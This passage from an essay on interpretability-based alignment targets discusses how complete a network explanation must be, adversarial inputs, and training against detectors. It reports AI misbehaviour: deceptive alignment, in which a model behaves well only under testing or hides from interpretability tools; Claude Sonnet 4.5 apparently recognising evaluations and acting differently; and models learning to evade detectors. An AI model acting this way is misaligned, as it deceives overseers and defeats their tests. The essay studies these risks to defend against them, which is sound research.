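A clause of this kind also has to name the inputs it covers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations in this field always cover behavior over some subset of the data. A mathematician commenting on an interpretability post asked whether researchers might explain a network on each of many small regions of data without ever finding one explanation that holds across all of them. If so, a target could still apply region by region, but someone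 would have to check that every relevant input falls into a region and that the network doesn't switch to worse behavior at the boundaries.

A cap on unexplained computation that developers checked only on ordinary text may fail on text that someone has optimized to break it. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) describes small networks in which the readout for one feature also responds slightly to others. If a readout responds with strength 1 to its own feature and 0.1 to each of 100 others, an attacker who spreads a change of fixed length over all of them can move the readout $\sqrt{1+100\times0.1^2}\approx1.41$ times as far as by changing the main feature alone. In the paper's networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

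The clause must also name the interventions, since the same abstraction can do well under mild ones and badly under severe ones, as in Asiaee's digit-recognition experiment. For the clinic, a reasonable minimum would be to give the unmapped parts the values they take on other bookings and instructions, and some values an adversary has searched for. Setting all the unmapped parts to zero would mainly test how well the network works when damaged.

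Finally, the clause needs an error measure and a rule for combining errors across inputs. Even if the average effect is below 0.05, the remainder could decide the outcome by itself on a few inputs. A cap on the worst-case effect would rule this out but is much harder to verify.

It isn't obvious what number to choose. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises the same problem for sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them, including work to lower their reconstruction error, and then found it unclear what a lower but nonzero error meant or how low the error needed to be.

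For an action, we can compare the cap with the chosen option's lead over the alternatives. Suppose the assistant picks the schedule with the highest score, and the remainder can change that schedule's lead over any other by at most 0.05. The remainder then can't reverse a choice with a lead of 0.2, but it might reverse one with a lead of 0.03. The clinic could send every decision with a lead of 0.05 or less to a person. How useful this is depends on how many decisions are that close.

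### Running the extracted program

Replacement removes the unexplained part of a model instead of measuring it. In the 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, asked how much of a model researchers must understand before they can say that it contains no deception circuits: "90%? 99%? 99.99%?" A commenter replied that if we understand 99.9% of a model, we can run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the other 0.1%. Ideally, the part we run would be capable enough to automate research. It could also serve as a trusted overseer while researchers work on the other 0.1%.

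An omission in the abstraction would then make the system less capable, but it couldn't have a hidden influence on the system's actions. This is a big advantage because lost capability is usually easier to notice than hidden influence. The loss could be severe, though. If the program is correct on 99.9% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it completes a 1,000-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

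Nanda agreed that the proposal might help if it were feasible, but doubted that running only the "understood" part would remove everything unwanted. An autoencoder's reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact strengths of its latents, much like leakage in concept bottleneck models, and a latent might not mean quite what researchers think. A program could also consist of a long tail of small rules that are each sensible but have unpredictable effects together. Researchers could therefore map every part of a network and still misunderstand some of them.

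Another commenter objected that explanations so far account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. This figure is rough and depends heavily on how it is measured, but it is far below 99.9%. Programs extracted today would lose a great deal of capability, as GPT-4 did when researchers inserted an autoencoder's reconstruction at just one layer.

### The case for covering the whole network

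The argument for requiring near-completeness is that many safety claims are about the absence of something. In the 2022 Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Elhage and colleagues say they want confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they consider a list of all its features a promising tool. Such a list would give them "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". It might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for.

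They have in mind a subtle claim, for instance that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. They do not expect to show that a model has no feature for deception at all, because people deceive each other, and a model that represents the world will represent that too. The claim about circuits is an absence claim about routes to an action, which is close to completeness for one class of outcomes.

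Superposition is the main obstacle to making the list because it makes feature directions overlap. If features didn't overlap, researchers could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations, and look for the next. But if two features lie at an angle of 60 degrees, removing the first direction also removes a quarter of the second feature's squared length. Elhage and colleagues thought that they could solve the problem for toy models, and for larger ones if a less capable model was acceptable, but every approach looked very difficult for modern language models.

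A list of features may also be unable to describe everything a network computes. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether such features are the basic units of all the network's computation. If they aren't, an auditor could check every item on the list and still miss some of the computation. Even with a perfect list, the auditor would still have to check the interactions between features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. Most pairs probably never matter, but an auditor who claims that a computation is absent needs a reason for skipping them.

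Hubinger's argument starts from deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it understands that it is in training. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that testers can't simulate, so no test input would reveal the deception. Understanding some parts of the model might expose the deception, but it could equally be in the other parts. A model that knew about interpretability tools could make detection even harder by rarely thinking about deceiving anyone.

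Hubinger asks only for tools that work on the networks that normal training produces, and developers may choose architectures that are easier to inspect. This partly addresses the hardness results, which concern the worst case over all networks. It doesn't help with a model that is actively evading inspection, which Hubinger treats as a separate and harder problem.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar hope for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Developers currently find jailbreaks only by trying them. Amodei writes that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. A claim to have blocked all jailbreaks is an absence claim, and it would have to cover inputs like the misspelled, scrambled request that circuit tracing failed on.

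Partial explanations can also do harm. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) warns that presenting an incomplete mechanism as an explanation creates a false sense of understanding and can lead researchers to mischaracterize the parts they did find. It criticizes many studies for treating the location of an important component as an explanation. A clinic that found a goal variable in its assistant might treat that finding as an explanation and relax its other checks.

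### Doubts about relying on it

Nanda does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe, through interpretability or any other method. One reason is that researchers can find evidence of a deception circuit, but rigorously showing that none exists seems extremely hard, because they might have missed it. Superposition and the errors of current tools would cause this problem even if the model were not trying to hide anything.

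Nanda used to argue that interpretability was the only realistic route to high reliability, because a deceptive system can fake its answers more easily than its thoughts. In the 2025 post, Nanda calls this an isolated demand for rigor, because the argument relies on interpretability to prove a system safe where behavioral tests can't, although interpretability has comparable problems. Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, so that a system would have to evade all of them. Nanda makes a large exception to the forecast for what vast numbers of AI researchers working on interpretability might achieve, which Nanda doesn't feel able to predict.

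Google DeepMind's team made this view its research strategy. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had given up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now chooses tasks on which it can measure progress with today's models. The companion post says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but poor at producing complete or precise explanations, so the team looks for uses that don't need high-confidence explanations.

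Its leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests and behaved accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that researchers found a direction in the activations that represented being evaluated, and that when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Finding this one variable was enough to show that the tests were misleading. But the experiment couldn't show that 8% was the true rate, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

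Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Full understanding could answer questions that behavior alone can't, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this to finding a software bug with a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, instead of printing a few values at a time. If we understand why an alignment method works, we also have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future systems.

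Gao thinks researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of full understanding. Every current technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures available, so techniques can improve a lot before anyone needs a better measure. This is a good argument for continuing the research, but an alignment target that used one of these measures would currently reject every model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* predicts a long path from small circuits for simple behaviors to a full understanding of the most powerful models.

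One reply to Gao's post argues that the goal is still unattainable even if a person only has to answer one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, the person must show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, which requires covering the whole model. The commenter had hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became more pessimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that suppress the right answer.

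None of these researchers claims that anyone can verify completeness for a leading model today, and they differ mainly on how much effort to spend on making it possible. If a target written now required full completeness, no current model would meet it. A cap for a few serious outcomes is a much weaker requirement. Meeting it for a large model would still be a major research achievement, and the measured value would be informative even if the model exceeded the cap.

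### Completeness against portability

A more complete abstraction usually fits fewer networks, which weakens one reason for writing targets over abstractions. Geiger and colleagues give training algorithms as an example. Stochastic gradient descent is a general procedure that programmers can implement in many ways. Adam is a version with a particular rule for updating the weights, and an implementation of Adam also needs a learning rate. Each added detail makes the description of one program more complete but excludes others that do the same job.

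Philosophers of science have debated whether such details make an explanation better. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) summarizes Carl Craver's account, in which a full mechanistic explanation includes all the causally relevant parts and operations. An algorithm for a neural network would then be only a "mechanism sketch", because it leaves out how the hardware carries out the computation. But the same computation can run on mechanical, electronic or magnetic hardware, and leaving the hardware out lets the description apply to all of them.

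Craver denies that more detail is always better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. An ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit things. A stronger reply is that an explanation needs only the details relevant to the exact contrast we want to explain. To explain why the assistant gave an appointment to one patient and not another, we need whatever would have changed that choice, which doesn't include the voltage of a transistor as long as the chip computes correctly.

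This removes much of the conflict. Suppose three versions of the two-path network have weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on $u$ and the rest on $v$. If the outcome is the sign of the weighted sum and $v$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, the abstraction with $u$ alone is complete for all three. If the outcome is the weighted sum itself, a complete abstraction has to include $v$ and its exact weight, so each network needs a different abstraction. In this example, completeness reduces portability only when the outcome differs between the networks.

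*Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), by Levy and Bechtel, suggests another way to keep a target general. They argue that scientists can often explain a mechanism's behavior by its pattern of causal connections, using tools such as graph theory, while leaving out the details of its parts. A target could likewise require every route from the operator's instruction to the schedule to pass through the goal variable, without saying how many layers or neurons carry it. Networks of very different sizes could meet this requirement. To check it, an auditor would still have to find all the routes in each network.

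The requirement can also stay the same while the abstraction changes. A developer could specify a fixed core, in which the instruction sets the goal variable, and the goal variable and the bookings determine the schedule. For each new network, researchers would then add the variables needed to bring the remainder under the cap. The target would have to restrict which variables they can add, because otherwise they could make the abstraction complete by including a second goal that competes with the first. The abstraction would then be accurate, but the assistant it describes would not be one the clinic wants.

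We can't leave the choice of detail to ordinary standards for a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such standards from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity and success on new data. One of them, being hard to vary, requires that no small change to an explanation $E$ improves

$$\log\mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the probability the explanation gives to the observed data and $k$ is its complexity. Suppose a hidden rule takes 200 bits to describe and matters on one input in a million, and an explanation without it loses 20 bits of accuracy each time. Over a million inputs, including the rule gains about 20 bits and costs 200, so the formula favors leaving it out. If that one input is where the system does something catastrophic, a safety target should insist on the rule anyway. It could do so by naming the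 outcome and applying the cap to the worst case.

### What training toward the target might do

If developers train toward an alignment target as well as test against it, training could reduce the unexplained computation, or it could move unwanted computation to where nobody is measuring. Hubinger illustrates the second possibility with a model that cares about gold coins. If developers penalize the model whenever a tool detects this, they might get a model that still cares about gold coins but in a way the tool no longer detects. In 2022, Hubinger considered progress on tools that could withstand such training "essentially nonexistent".

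The two-path network shows why this could happen without any intention to deceive. Let the output be $wu+sv$, where both units copy the input, and suppose good performance requires $w+s=1$. Developers want to discourage the behavior but have mapped only $u$, so they train on the loss

$$(1-w-s)^2+w^2.$$

The loss reaches zero at $w=0$ and $s=1$. The behavior is unchanged, but all of it now passes through the unmapped unit. If the developers also penalize $s^2$, the best solution is $w=s=\tfrac13$. The output falls to two thirds of its original size, so the penalty weakens the behavior instead of relocating it. They can add that second penalty only if they know about $v$ or can measure the effect of everything unmapped.

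Training can also favor the mapped route. In the presence target for the clinic, it rewards the assistant when swapping its goal variable changes the schedule as predicted. A loss that compares the size of the effect can also remove a parallel route, as interchange intervention training would in the 0.7/0.3 network. By contrast, penalizing a forbidden variable rewards any route that the detector doesn't cover. Absence targets therefore need a measure of the remainder more than presence targets do, especially if developers train on them.

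Real networks have many more than two routes, and training may find it easier to change the behavior than to hide it. Google DeepMind's team is cautiously hopeful about methods that use a model's internals to steer training, such as removing the directions for an unwanted concept during fine-tuning so that the model learns a different solution. The team expects all such methods to fail under enough pressure, but they seem most promising to it where a modest push makes a good alternative solution easier to learn than a way around the intervention.

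There is little direct evidence that training moves computation into the remainder, and the argument rests mostly on incentives like those in the toy example. There is better evidence that the remainder could support such a shift. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a behavior suppressed through a sparse autoencoder's features can return through the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not represent. The same uncertainty applies to lie detectors. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* says that developers could use them to help align models if they proved robust to optimization pressure, but that research has not yet reached that point.

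Some commenters on Gao's post think this problem limits every approach that finds a warning signal and then optimizes against it. One suggests that full understanding would be less vulnerable, because developers could see why a problem arose and correct the cause. The same commenter expects obfuscation to develop more slowly if developers use the signal to choose between approaches than if they train on it directly.

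Training against a test could make it much less useful. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a model with a hidden path, and a test of the remainder detects 90% of hidden paths with no false alarms. If developers discard every model that fails, about 1.1% of the models that pass have a hidden path. If training against the test lowered its detection rate to 10%, that share would rise to about 9%, almost as high as with no test. Developers could reserve some inputs and interventions for testing only, and replace them once the results have influenced many design choices.
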